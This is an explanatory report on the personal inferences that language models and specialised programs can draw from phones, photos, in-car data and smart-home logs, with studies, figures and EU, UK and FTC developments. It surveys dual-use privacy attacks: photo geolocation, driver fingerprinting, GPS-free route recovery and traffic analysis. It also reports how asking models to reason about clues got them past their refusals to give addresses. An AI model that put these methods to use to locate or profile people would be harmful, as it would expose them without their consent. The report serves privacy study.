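*EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (Roussanov, Vibbert and Vermosen, 2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board expects agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification, a change the Board has begun to take into account in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2026) adds that organisations should periodically reassess whether their data are still anonymous as AI improves, but reassessment will not help with copies that a broker has already sold.

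The draft also addresses the objection that identifying people without their consent is often illegal. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* explains that the Board assumes people will obey the law unless there is concrete evidence that they are reasonably likely not to, such as weak enforcement or gains that outweigh the costs. Cheap agents lower those costs, so they also weaken this assumption. Public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to PPC Land.

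Hackers stole data on more than 5.6 million payment cards from the British retailer DSG, mostly without the holders' names. DSG argued that its legal duty to protect personal data didn't cover theft by people who couldn't identify the customers. Stalla-Bourdillon reports that the UK Court of Appeal rejected that argument in February 2026. A company that can identify people has to protect their data even from thieves who can't. An assistant's operator usually knows its users' names, so it would find it hard to avoid the same duty for their location logs.

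The legal definition of personal data could still change. The European Commission has proposed a new wording as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which Stalla-Bourdillon describes as controversial. In October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

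## What can a model infer from a phone's location, photos, calendar and contacts together?

A location trace rarely shows why someone went to a place, but other data on the same phone often do. The teacher's calendar might contain "Dad oncology 13:15" on Tuesday, and her contacts might include the clinic. A model that read these alongside her diary of stays would probably stop describing her as a cancer patient and describe her father as one, even though he has never given any app permission to collect anything about him.

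Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference on real phones in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. Their app, PRIVA-SEE, asked 465 adults in the United States for access to their contacts, calendar, location and photos. Language models guessed sensitive facts about each person, who then rated five of the guesses. Facebook and Instagram collect all four kinds of data, according to their listings in Google's app store, so an ordinary app could make similar guesses.

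### How PRIVA-SEE made its guesses

Radway and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The app collected up to 5,000 calendar entries, up to 5,000 contacts, the phone's current position, ten photos and, on iPhones, reminders. It did not collect past locations, so it had no record of the routines that programs use to predict traits from movement alone.

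Most phones hold far more than ten photos, so the app looked for revealing ones. It favoured screenshots, the owner's favourites, photos with coordinates, and folders with names such as "private" or "secret". It treated the most common coordinates as home and picked out photos taken far from there as likely holidays or other events. It sharpened images of receipts and identity documents so that a model could read the text.

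A server turned the phone's coordinates into an address and cut each contact down to a name, an area code and an organisation. The organisation is useful because people often use that field to record how they know someone, for example "Tinder". Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) processed the text, and a vision version of Llama 3.2 (90 billion) processed the photos. Both models were prompted to guess sensitive matters such as politics, relationships and diagnoses. A final step selected the five guesses that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. Producing them took less than three minutes on average.

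The models drafted their guesses from each kind of data separately, though a few of the published explanations combine two sources, such as a clinic in the contacts and the region where the phone was. The study mostly measures what the four sources reveal separately, and gives little evidence of how much more a model could learn by reasoning across them. A model would have to do that to work out that the teacher's father is the patient.

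### What the models inferred

The participants rated 48.8% of the 2,325 guesses as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, 3.6% as neither accurate nor inaccurate, 13.1% as somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate.

Of the guesses the system selected to show, 24.7% concerned location, 17.4% money, 11.3% relationships, 9.6% employment, 8.5% medical conditions, 4.5% religion, 2.6% mental health and 2.4% politics. Radway and colleagues don't give accuracy by topic, so their results can't show whether the models guessed illnesses more accurately than incomes.

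Some of the guesses that participants confirmed were very personal. One user's calendar had entries about the side effects of Concerta, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and about celebrating two months of taking it. The model inferred that the user had ADHD. Another calendar listed blood tests and appointments with cancer and heart specialists, and the model inferred that a relative had cancer. In a third case, the contacts included a children's genetics department, and the model guessed that the user, or someone close to the user, had a child with a genetic condition.

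Other correct guesses depended more on luck. For example, the model inferred that one person belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many of its members lived nearby.

The models had to explain each guess, and they cited location most often, in 36.3% of explanations, and photos least often, in 15.1%. Guesses that cited location were less accurate than those that cited telephone area codes (62.3% accurate), calendar entries and reminders (59.3%), contacts (53.9%) or screenshots (52.9%). This is unsurprising, because a single position reveals little about someone beyond what their neighbours are like.

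When participants explained what was wrong with a guess or its reasoning, a third of the errors were wrong assumptions about income. The model tended to assume that people in a rich area were rich. Prolific attracts people with low incomes, and 28.7% of the participants earned under $25,000, so the method might make fewer mistakes about income in the general population.

The breakdown by source relies on the models' own explanations, which aren't always sound. In one explanation, the model cited the user's browser history, which the app never collected. The history may have appeared in a screenshot, but the model may equally have made it up.

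Many guesses involved people other than the phone's owner. About 70% were about the user, 23.9% were about "the user or someone close to them", 9.6% were about a family member or a relationship, and 2.2% were about a child. These categories overlap because one guess can cover several people. A few guesses were specific enough to identify someone, with 2.3% containing the name of a user, friend or relative and 1.9% an exact address. The models also attached facts to the wrong person. One inferred from photos that a user rode horses, but the rider was the user's daughter. That guess would probably still be useful to an advertiser selling riding lessons. Errors of this type made up 11.9% of the total.

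### Is 48.8% a good score?

It is hard to say, because the study has no baseline. Vague statements are easy to call accurate, and nearly a quarter of the guesses contained the phrase "you or someone close to you" or something like it. Suppose that a condition affects 5% of people, and that a participant counts eight friends and relatives as close. The chance that at least one of the nine has it is:

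1 − 0.95^9 = 37%

A program that printed the sentence for everyone, without reading any data, would be right more than a third of the time. A better test would show participants some guesses the system made about someone else and count how many they also rated as accurate.

The final filter also raised the score. If the models drafted forty guesses about someone and ten were right, a good filter could keep five, three of them right, which would raise precision from 25% to 60%. A real adversary would filter too, so the score is a fair measure of how far to trust the guesses it would act on, but it doesn't measure recall, the share of true facts about a person that the models found.

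Some of the guesses involved hardly any inference. The system read one person's car insurer and policy number off a photographed insurance card. From another person's calendar, it reported that they had attended counselling by Zoom, with the therapist's name and the dates. These are serious leaks, but the facts were already written down in the data, and a text search could have found many of them.

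The participants' ratings are better evidence than the labels in the Reddit study, which researchers inferred from the comments, because people know facts about themselves such as whether they have ADHD. But participants may be too generous to a guess that is nearly right, or unwilling to confirm an embarrassing one.

Other features of the study probably made the system look weaker than it could be. Radway and colleagues had eight graphics processors, and their system needed to finish within about three minutes or participants might have given up. Ten photos is a tiny part of most albums, and a week of locations would have revealed a workplace, a clinic or a church. Participants could restrict access to as few as ten photos and thirty contacts. The Llama models were far behind the best models available when the study came out in September 2026.

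Radway and colleagues therefore describe their accuracy figures as lower bounds. They are probably right that a large company could learn much more, but its accuracy percentage could be higher or lower than theirs, because a better model might make bolder, more specific guesses and be right no more often.

### The comparison with data brokers

To put their result in context, Radway and colleagues cite a finding that data brokers were only 24.4% accurate on age and gender. The figure comes from *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019), which compared brokers' labels for internet users with the same people's survey answers. It is the average accuracy of 11 brokers on one label, "male aged 25 to 54".

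| Label | Share of labelled people who fit | Share of everyone who fits |
|---|---|---|
| Male aged 25–54, brokers only | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Male aged 25–54, with ad-buying software | 59% | 26.5% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |

The brokers' 24.4% is slightly worse than picking people at random, and it is their weakest result in the table. They were right about interests far more often than PRIVA-SEE, but that doesn't make them better, since most people like sports and the participants defined interests broadly. The labels and the guesses differ too much for either percentage to show which method is more accurate.

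The more important difference is that the brokers' labels in this test were broad categories that fit millions of people, while PRIVA-SEE could infer that a particular person takes a particular drug. It did so without any record of what that person had browsed or bought.

### What a single photo reveals

A photo can also reveal where someone took it, even without coordinates attached. For *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Lu and colleagues took 500 iPhone photos in six parts of California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. They showed each photo to 13 models, asked "Where is it?" and requested an address. They also gave the task to 268 people recruited online, who could search the internet but had little experience of locating photos.

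The main measure was the share of photos placed within 564 metres (1,850 feet) of the right spot, the distance within which California's privacy law treats a location as precise and therefore sensitive. The people placed 6.0% of photos that closely, compared with 19.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17.4% for GPT-5 and 14.7% for OpenAI's o3. When GPT-5 could name three places, at least one was close enough for 22.0% of the photos. Half of GPT-5's single answers were within 4.4 km of the right spot, compared with 37 km for the people.

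The models relied on clues such as building styles, plants, street signs, licence plates and the design of rubbish bins. Some photos were staged with house numbers or licence plates in view, so the models may be less accurate on ordinary snapshots. Accuracy was about 11 points lower for photos of homes than for photos of people in public, and about another 3 points lower when the photo showed a person at home. It was lower still for reflections, which Luo and colleagues included because a stalker had found the address of Ena Matsuoka, a Japanese singer, from a reflection in her eyes.

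When asked for one place, Anthropic's Claude models gave an address for only 9% to 24% of the photos. Asking models to discuss the clues before answering made them give addresses much more often. Claude Opus 4 then gave an address for 94% of the photos on which it had previously given none, although fewer than 4% of these were close enough. GPT-4o did so for 74%, and 11.6% of the photos were close enough. Luo and colleagues also tried five defences. One, a safety filter from Meta, labelled every photo as safe, and blurring the obvious clues left others that the models could use. Refusing every such request would also turn away people who, as *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* points out, have valid reasons to ask where a picture comes from.

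Results from late 2026 are similar, but they use different photos and a wider limit of 1 km. In *Not Where You Think* (2026), an attack using Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of photos within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km, which is usually close enough to identify the city. Its median error was 9 km, but its average error was 521 km because a few guesses were on or near the opposite side of the world. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) used 4,536 photos from Flickr. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% of them within 1 km and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2%. The tests are too different to show how fast the models are improving, but in all of them the model failed to get within 1 km for about three photos in four.

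Jiang and colleagues' main finding was that the standard tests overstated how well many specialised programs locate photos. These programs look for similar photos in a collection with known locations. In four of the five standard tests, more than half the photos came from photographers whose other pictures were in that collection, so the programs were partly recognising the photographer. Once the researchers removed those pictures, the best specialised program's score on the Flickr test fell from 32.7% to 12.1%, below both general models.

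An app with access to a whole album could use the same shortcut that flawed these tests, copying a photo's location from a similar picture by the same person. For 568 of the Flickr photos, the closest match in the collection was another picture by the same person. Copying that picture's location was accurate to within 1 km for 78% of them, compared with 5% when copying from the closest match by anyone else. Deleting the coordinates from one sensitive photo therefore does little to hide where it was taken if the rest of the album still has them.

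Photos also show what their owners look like. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) gave models invented social media profiles, first with text only and then with pictures. The pictures raised the average score for age from 7 to 44, and Gemini's score for sex reached 99.8. No model scored above 6 for income, which has been hard to infer from nearly every kind of data so far. A worn camera could supply far more such images than people choose to post.

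### Do people expect these inferences, and do they mind?

People agree to share data without being told what a model might infer from it. Android's permission request names the data but doesn't have to give a reason. Apple requires developers to give a reason, which usually describes the benefits. Radway and colleagues suggest that the request should also mention likely inferences, such as where the user lives and works.

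Without a warning, people are poor at anticipating what a model can infer. Wang and colleagues asked 240 Americans to say which facts a model could infer from comments, and then to rewrite the comments. The participants recognised 67% of the cases in which it could infer location but only 21% for occupation. Random answers would have been right 40% of the time, because two of the five options counted as "yes". Only 8% of the participants spotted the right fact in all four of their comments. Their level of concern hardly varied with the type of fact, and 28% weren't at all concerned about any of the four. But the comments were invented, so the participants' own privacy wasn't at risk.

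The PRIVA-SEE participants were reading about themselves, and many became more cautious. Before and after using the app, they rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media app each kind of access. In Radway and colleagues' statistical model, a person who had an even chance of being comfortable beforehand had about a 24% chance afterwards for photos, 31% for the calendar, 32% for location and 37% for contacts. The contacts figure is doubtful because its reported margin of error is about fifty times smaller than the others, which suggests a calculation error.

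Comfort fell most among people who had disliked the guesses. Radway and colleagues add that it fell most when the guesses were also accurate, but their estimates don't support this. For photos, calendar and location, accuracy could easily have had no effect.

In an optional comment at the end, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions, 28% said they wouldn't, and thirteen people said they would now be happier to share. These are stated intentions from people who had just finished a study about privacy, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked participants' phone settings a month later.

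Participants were comfortable with 66% of the model's accurate guesses but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some feared the consequences of a mistake. One person with little money worried that a burglar or the tax authorities might believe the model's high estimate of their income. Another participant was pleased to seem richer than they were.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* reports a similar pattern among 18 regular ChatGPT users, who rated 215 inferences from their own conversations. They judged 77% accurate and felt more curiosity than distress. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.7, for the 23 inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising. It averaged 3.2 for those they found intrusive but unsurprising. Many participants were worried that they couldn't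 see how the system had reached its conclusion. The group was small and used AI heavily, so the public may be less comfortable.

Participants did not welcome all 166 accurate inferences. They thought 23 were of no use to the system. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work, for example, saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Several participants objected when the model treated a class assignment or a pasted job advertisement as a fact about them.

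Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inferences. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company used them to improve later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Even when only the AI company would use the inferences, participants were less comfortable with those about relationships (3.11) than those about interests (4.17). A participant in the PRIVA-SEE study gave one reason for this. The model had linked them to addiction recovery, and they didn't want it to be obvious who in their life was recovering if those people weren't comfortable with that.

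## What could an assistant in a car infer about the people in it?

When the teacher connects her phone to her car, the car's assistant can use the phone's calendar and messages. The car also records how she drives and who sits beside her. A single company or model with access to both can connect a trip with the reason for it.

### What in-car assistants can reach

On 20 October 2026, Google began adding Personal Intelligence to Android Auto, the software that shows a phone's apps on a car's screen. Personal Intelligence lets Google's assistant, Gemini, draw on a person's other Google data. *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that cars with "Google built-in", which run Google's software themselves, will get the feature in the coming months. According to Google's *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android*, more than 250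 million cars are compatible with Android Auto, and over 100 models from 16 brands have Google built-in. Far fewer drivers will have turned Personal Intelligence on.

Gemini can now combine information from Gmail, Calendar, Photos and Maps while someone drives. *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto* (Leong, 2026) gives the example of a driver who says "Take me to my doctor's appointment". Gemini finds the address in the calendar and starts the navigation, which requires information about the purpose of the trip. Google also lists Search and YouTube history among the data that Gemini may use. In cars with Google built-in, Gemini can adjust the heating and seats and, according to Google, track the battery.

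S&P Global reports that General Motors (GM) is adding Gemini to about 4 million American cars from model year 2022 onwards. GM also planned to introduce its own assistant later in 2026, tuned on its vehicle data and shaped by OnStar, its connected-car service. A carmaker's own assistant could use signals from the pedals and steering wheel more easily than one from another company.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying FAQ, Gemini always collects some location data, and it may receive a precise position from Android Auto even if the user has turned precise location off in the Google app. Before storing a position with the user's Gemini activity, Google broadens it to an area of more than 3 square kilometres with at least 1,000 users.

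This hides the coordinates, but the conversation may still contain the destination. If the teacher says "Take me to Harbour Cancer Clinic", the name stays in her saved chat, by default for 18 months. She can limit Google to saving future chats for up to 72 hours, but Gemini then loses access to Gmail and Calendar. If she leaves saving on, Google may use the chats to train its models, and human reviewers read some of them. Google disconnects reviewed chats from her account and keeps them for up to three years. It says it doesn't use Gemini chats for advertising.

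### Recognising the driver

A car's computers exchange messages over an internal network, usually a controller area network or CAN bus. The messages include speed, engine revolutions, pedal positions and steering angle, often many times a second. In plain words, half a second of the teacher's drive might look like this:

```
Tue 12:58:31.0  speed 47 km/h  brake  0%  steering  2° left
Tue 12:58:31.5  speed 44 km/h  brake 18%  steering  9° left
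```

People brake and turn in slightly different ways, so a program can learn to tell them apart. In *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting*, Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues (2016) had 15 people drive the same 2009 saloon, first in a car park and then on a loop of about 50 miles around Seattle. They trained a classifier for each of the 105 pairs of drivers to pick which of the two a new stretch of data resembled more. The method then chose the driver picked most often. With 90% of each person's data used for training, it identified all 15 drivers correctly, whereas guessing would be right about 7% of the time. With plenty of training data, the brake pedal alone gave very high accuracy.

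The perfect score probably overstates how well this would work in ordinary life. Everyone drove the same car on the same route, and a classifier trained and tested on parts of one drive may partly learn that day's traffic. However, Enev and colleagues found that recognizing drivers across several days was feasible.

*Driver Identification Using Automobile Sensor Data from a Single Turn* (Hallac et al., 2016) used recordings from Audi test cars on real roads. From one turn, a program picked the right driver out of two 76.9% of the time and out of five 50.1% of the time. A normal trip has many turns, and if errors at each turn were independent, a majority vote over five turns would raise the two-driver figure to about 92%. The errors won't be fully independent, because being in a hurry, for example, can affect how someone drives throughout a trip.

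Carmakers don't usually publish which parts of a CAN message carry which signal, but this secrecy does little to stop drivers being identified. Remeli, Lestyán and colleagues (2019) trained ordinary machine-learning programs on the undecoded messages of 33 drivers and recognised drivers with 75% to 85% accuracy. Later work has reached 97% from raw vehicle-network data. Accuracy depends heavily on how many drivers the program has to choose between, and none of these results shows that a program could pick out one person among a million by their braking.

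The small samples matter less for a family car, which may have only two or three regular drivers. An insurer could use a program that identifies drivers to work out whether a teenager is driving a parent's car. The carmaker might be able to identify the teacher without one, because her seat moves to memory position 2 whenever she gets in.

### Recovering a route without GPS

Removing coordinates from a car's data doesn't necessarily hide where it went. If someone knows where a trip began, speed alone gives the distance to each slowdown, and a road map shows which routes have a junction there:

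1. The teacher leaves home and drives at 50 km/h for 72 seconds, which is 1,000 metres.
2. She slows to 15 km/h for a few seconds, probably to turn. Suppose only three junctions lie about a kilometre from her home by road.
3. She drives at 30 km/h for two minutes, another 1,000 metres, and stops. Only one of the three junctions leads to a traffic light at that distance.

Drivers also slow down for cyclists and queues, so the program has to allow for stretches that don't quite fit the map. Gao, Firner and colleagues (2014) wrote such a program for *Elastic Pathing* and tested it on hundreds of trips, giving it the driver's home as the starting point, which an insurer would know. Its guess was within 250 metres of the destination for roughly one trip in ten and within 500 metres for about one in five. That is poor accuracy for a single trip, but a commuter's repeated trips give the program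 many attempts at the same destination.

The steering angle adds the direction and sharpness of each turn. Over ten turns, it narrows 1,024 possible sequences of left and right to one, which can then be matched to a map. *SPy* (Pesé, Pu and Shin, 2020) recovered the exact route from steering data with up to 71% accuracy. An assistant with permission to read the steering angle can therefore sometimes work out where the car is.

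When drivers share trip and sensor data through built-in Maps, Google says it links the data to an identifier that resets regularly, rather than to the driver's account or vehicle. This prevents anyone from accumulating years of movements under one identifier. How well it hides a driver depends on how often the identifier resets, because one trip from home to work is often enough to distinguish a person.

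### What a language model would add

The programs above are specialised classifiers and map-matching algorithms, not language models. A language model would be a strange choice for telling drivers apart by their braking, but it would be more useful for interpreting the programs' output alongside place names, messages and speech.

In the example of the teacher's Tuesday, a classifier could confirm that she was driving, the car log would show the passenger missing from her phone trace, and her calendar would give the purpose of the trip. With all three, a model would probably no longer mistake her for the patient and would correctly infer that her father is ill.

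Researchers do not appear to have published a test of what a language model can infer about the people in a car from real vehicle logs. Any estimate has to combine the vehicle studies with results on phones and surveys.

| Inference | Nearest evidence | Status for an in-car assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Which of a few people is driving | All 15 drivers correct in Enev and colleagues' test; 75–85% accuracy with 33 drivers | Measured, with specialised classifiers |
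| Route or destination without GPS | Up to 71% of routes from steering; destination within 250 metres for about 10% of trips from speed | Measured, with map-matching programs |
| Driver's home from GPS | Krumm came within 61 metres for half of 172 drivers | Measured, with simple rules |
| Purpose of a trip from calendar and messages | Participants rated 48.8% of Radway and colleagues' guesses from phone data accurate | Likely by analogy |
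| Age or children at home from trips | 49% and 76% accuracy in Uğurel and colleagues' survey test, against baselines of 30% and 67% | Likely by analogy, with modest gains |
| Income or gender from driving habits | Little or no gain over the baseline in the same survey test | Unlikely to work well |
| Mood, quarrels or drinking from pedals and speech | No direct test with a language model | Speculative |

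The 48.8% figure is probably too low for trips the driver has written down, since a calendar entry that says "oncology" makes the purpose easy to infer. It may be too high for unexplained trips, because the guesses behind it also drew on photos and contacts. An assistant with access to a calendar would probably be right about the purpose of most appointments listed there, and often wrong about other stops.

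Driving habits are generally weak evidence about a person, but health may be an exception. Bayat, Babulal and colleagues (2021) followed 139 older drivers with GPS and trained a program that could help distinguish people with early biological signs of Alzheimer's disease, but no symptoms, from people without those signs. Nearly half of the group had the signs. Fewer people would in an ordinary population of drivers, so a larger share of those the program flagged would not have them. The study suggests that driving records contain medical information that most drivers wouldn't think to protect, but it doesn't suggest that an assistant could find that information by reading a log.

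Cabin cameras could add evidence about tiredness, passengers and what people are doing. New cars in the European Union must warn drivers who seem drowsy or distracted, and many manufacturers do this with a camera pointed at the driver's face. EU rules bar these warning systems from continuously recording or keeping data beyond what the warning needs. The rules don't stop a carmaker from installing another camera for video calls or security, which would have different rules on storage.

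### Passengers and shared cars

An assistant on a phone usually serves one person, but in a car anyone can talk to it. Google's *Chat with Gemini in your car* warns that Gemini on Android Auto is available to everyone in the vehicle, including children, though the warning mainly concerns what children might hear. A passenger's words could also become part of the driver's profile. If the teacher's niece asks about the side effects of an antidepressant through her aunt's phone, the chat is saved to her aunt's account. Google says Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise its answers when its memory feature is on.

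The user can correct some of these errors by asking Gemini "What do you know about me?" and editing the summary of what it remembers. The niece can't do this from her own account, and she may not know that a conversation exists. Gemini can also activate by accident, for example when it mistakes a noise for "Hey Google", and a recording may begin a few seconds before activation.

Passengers can also learn about the driver from the assistant. HotHardware's *Google Expands Gemini AI to Cars With Built-In Android* describes Gemini summarising text messages aloud. This is convenient when the driver is alone, but any passengers would hear the summaries too.

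An assistant that assumes a shared car has only one driver will merge several people's habits. Suppose a teacher drives the car to school and her husband drives it to a casino on Friday nights. From the trips alone, a model may infer that the driver is a teacher with a gambling problem. Driver recognition would correct the mistake about her, but it would also create an accurate profile of him, even if he had never signed in to the car.

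### What carmakers say they collect

Caltrider, Rykov and MacDonald (2023) reviewed the privacy terms of 25 car brands for the Mozilla Foundation, and none met Mozilla's minimum standards. Of the brands, 84% reserved the right to share personal data and 76% the right to sell it. Nissan listed sexual activity and health diagnoses among the data it might collect, and said it could infer drivers' intelligence, abilities and psychological trends. Subaru considered passengers to have agreed to its terms by riding in a car with connected services.

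These terms describe what the companies reserve the right to do, and lawyers often write them broadly. Nissan's list doesn't prove that any Nissan has detected sexual activity. But reserving the right to infer intelligence and psychological traits matters more now that a model can produce descriptions of them on request, whether or not they are accurate.

Few drivers will have read their car's privacy policy. *LADFA* (Yuan, Matyunin and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about a million privacy policies, which found that a typical one takes roughly two years of American college education to understand. The team built a tool that uses a language model to extract who receives which data and for what purpose, and tried it on the policies of ten carmakers' apps. Three experts from the team rated its output, with average scores between 6 and 7 out of 7 on most tasks. A tool like this could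 help a buyer compare policies, though it can only find what the company chose to disclose.

Outsiders may also be able to reach what a carmaker can. De Vincenzi, Pesé and colleagues (2024) mention in *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* that in 2024 the security researcher Sam Curry and his team showed they could remotely control functions of Kia cars using only the licence plate.

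### The case against General Motors

The clearest example of a carmaker misusing driving data comes from GM, and it involved no language model. In a January 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that GM and OnStar used a misleading enrolment process to sign drivers up for OnStar and the Smart Driver feature. GM presented Smart Driver as a way for people to assess their own driving. The FTC also alleged that the companies collected precise locations as often as every three seconds, along with records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving, and sold the data.

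Recording a car's position every three seconds produces 1,200 points per hour of driving, a hundred times as many as in the teacher's phone records. The buyers included consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals for companies such as insurers. The FTC said insurers had used these reports to deny coverage and set prices. To do this, they needed only a count of events such as hard braking, attached to a named customer. GM closed Smart Driver in 2024, before the FTC's complaint.

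The FTC finalised its order on 14 January 2026, keeping the proposed five-year ban on giving drivers' data to consumer reporting agencies. For the order's full 20 years, GM must, with limited exceptions such as sending a car's location to emergency services:

- get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected vehicles
- let American customers request a copy of their data and ask for its deletion
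- let them turn off the collection of precise location, where the car's technology allows it
- let them opt out of the collection of location and driver behaviour data

The order mainly controls the collection and sale of data. GM can still draw inferences for its own services from data that drivers have agreed to provide, so the order's effect on GM's planned assistant will depend on how clearly the company describes those inferences when it asks for consent.

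## What could an assistant in a home infer from devices, cameras and wearables?

When the teacher gets home, her phone stops moving, and her location trace shows little more than her address until morning. But her locks, plugs, cameras and watch keep recording in the home, where people most expect privacy. They also record other people in the house who never chose to have the devices.

### Sleep, meals and absences

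A lock or a plug records only that something happened and when, and an electricity meter records only a quantity. The timing reveals much of the rest. These invented readings come from the teacher's meter on the same Tuesday as her other logs:

```
00:30-06:30   0.05 kWh in each half hour
06:30-07:00   0.95 kWh
07:00-07:30   0.20 kWh
07:30-15:00   0.05 kWh in each half hour
15:00-15:30   0.20 kWh
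18:00-18:30   1.05 kWh
```

The lowest reading, 0.05 kWh in half an hour, is a steady 100 watts, roughly what a fridge, a router and a few appliances on standby use. Readings stay at this level when everyone is asleep or out. The overnight low ends with a peak of 0.95 kWh, which is consistent with an electric shower, since 9 kilowatts for six minutes uses 0.9 kWh. The smaller readings at seven and three are consistent with a kettle, and the evening peak with an oven.

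The electricity meter can't distinguish an empty house from one where a night worker is asleep, but the lock's log can. It shows the door locking at 07:37 and unlocking at 15:20, so the house was probably empty in between. Two shower peaks on most mornings suggest two occupants, although one person might shower twice, and showers wouldn't cause a peak in a house that heats its water with gas. A dishwasher on a timer can also make an empty house look occupied. Such mistakes matter less with several months of data, because most accidental patterns don't repeat the way a routine does.

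### What a neighbour or an internet provider can infer

Smart devices usually encrypt what they send, but encryption doesn't hide when a device sends data or how much. *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017) recorded the traffic of several devices in a laboratory. An observer could infer someone's sleeping pattern from a sleep monitor's traffic and tell from a smart switch's traffic when an appliance went on or off.

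*Spying on the Smart Home* (Apthorpe, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) showed that an internet provider could infer activities at home from the internet traffic of smart devices. About 40 kilobytes per second of extra traffic, or roughly 100 gigabytes a month, was enough to hide those activities. This protects people from someone watching the connection but not from the companies that run the devices, which receive the data anyway.

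Later systems used machine learning on wireless signals, which anyone nearby can pick up. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025), one of them, IoTBeholder, infers people's behaviour from signal fluctuations and cycles of use in Wi-Fi traffic. The system requires expert knowledge and a carefully prepared training dataset, which most neighbours don't have.

In *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026) tested what someone with modest computing skills could learn from a home's wireless traffic. With the residents' consent, they recorded three weeks of traffic in a five-room flat, using three Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers) and simple scripts. Without decrypting anything, they identified devices partly from the manufacturer codes in their network addresses, then worked out when each device was in use and roughly where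 it was.

On one day, the resident's phone was silent until 05:00, nearly idle until 09:00 and then busy for an hour and a half. On a weekday, steady laptop traffic from one part of the flat indicated work, and activity shifted to the television and games console in the late afternoon. When two guests stayed overnight, their phones appeared as unfamiliar devices, and the researchers could infer when the guests slept.

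Eavesdropping was easier in this test than it would be for a real neighbour. The Raspberry Pis stood in the flat's own living room, which represented the flat next door, so the signals only had to cross interior walls. Roszeitis and colleagues also recorded signals while the devices were being installed, when the companion apps sent the home's Wi-Fi password unencrypted. A neighbour would have to be listening on that day to capture it. Roszeitis and colleagues didn't report what share of their guesses about routines was right, so the study shows that the method can work but not how often.

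None of these attacks used a language model. Someone could give a model the resulting timeline and ask about the resident's job or health, but how well that would work is unknown.

### How well language models interpret a home's log

The assistant in a home has a much better log than the neighbour does, with device names, rooms and exact states. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell when something in such a log was wrong, for example an air conditioner cooling a room while the heater is on, or a door left unlocked while everyone is out.

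The test has 4,400 samples, half of them normal. Of the 4,400, 2,000 are snapshots of 62 devices at one moment, and the other 2,400 are histories of 20 to 4,732 events. The table gives results for four of the models. A false alarm is a normal sample that the model labels abnormal. The first row is the calculated score for a program that labels every sample abnormal.

| Model | Snapshots: F1 | Snapshots: false alarms | Histories: F1 | Histories: false alarms |
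|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "abnormal" | 66.7% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 5.5% | 57.1% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 79.3% | 29.7% | 66.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 47.2% | 67.6% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6% | 41.8% | 59.3% | 40.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 score on histories, 67.6%, but labelling every history abnormal would score almost as well. Accuracy is more informative here. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the ten models with full scores, at about 82% on snapshots and 63% on histories, compared with 50% for guessing on each. The models also had difficulty identifying the devices responsible.

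This matters for privacy because it takes a history to reveal a routine, and the models handled histories worst. Some had particular trouble with who was at home. DeepSeek-V3, for example, did worse on abnormal occupancy than on any other kind of problem in the histories.

However, SmartBench is only indirect evidence about inferring personal facts. A model looking for a fault has to detect one odd event among hundreds, whereas a model inferring a routine can use months of repeated events. Zou and colleagues also told the models what kind of household produced each history, such as a single adult office worker, which an adversary would have to infer. GPT-5 wrote many of the samples, so they partly reflect the model's assumptions about normal life. SmartBench also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026.

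*EdgeWisePersona* (2025) tested whether small language models could reconstruct user profiles from conversations with a smart home. The users were invented, and a large language model wrote the conversations from their profiles. The small models could reconstruct the profiles to some extent, but they were worse than large ones at inferring complex routines. Because the conversations were written to match the profiles, the test can't show whether real people's habits would be as easy to reconstruct.

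There appears to be no published study of how accurately a language model can infer private traits from the logs of real homes. Claims that a home assistant could infer a resident's income, religion or relationships from lights and locks are therefore extrapolations. There is much better support for inferring sleep, absence and the presence of guests, because the timing of device activity shows these directly.

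### What video reveals about people

Cameras give a model far more information than switches do. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied video from wearable cameras, which show what the wearer sees but rarely the wearer's face. The study used 5,625 clips of people doing activities in 131 places and another 4,000 of people at home, each paired with video of the wearer filmed from another viewpoint.

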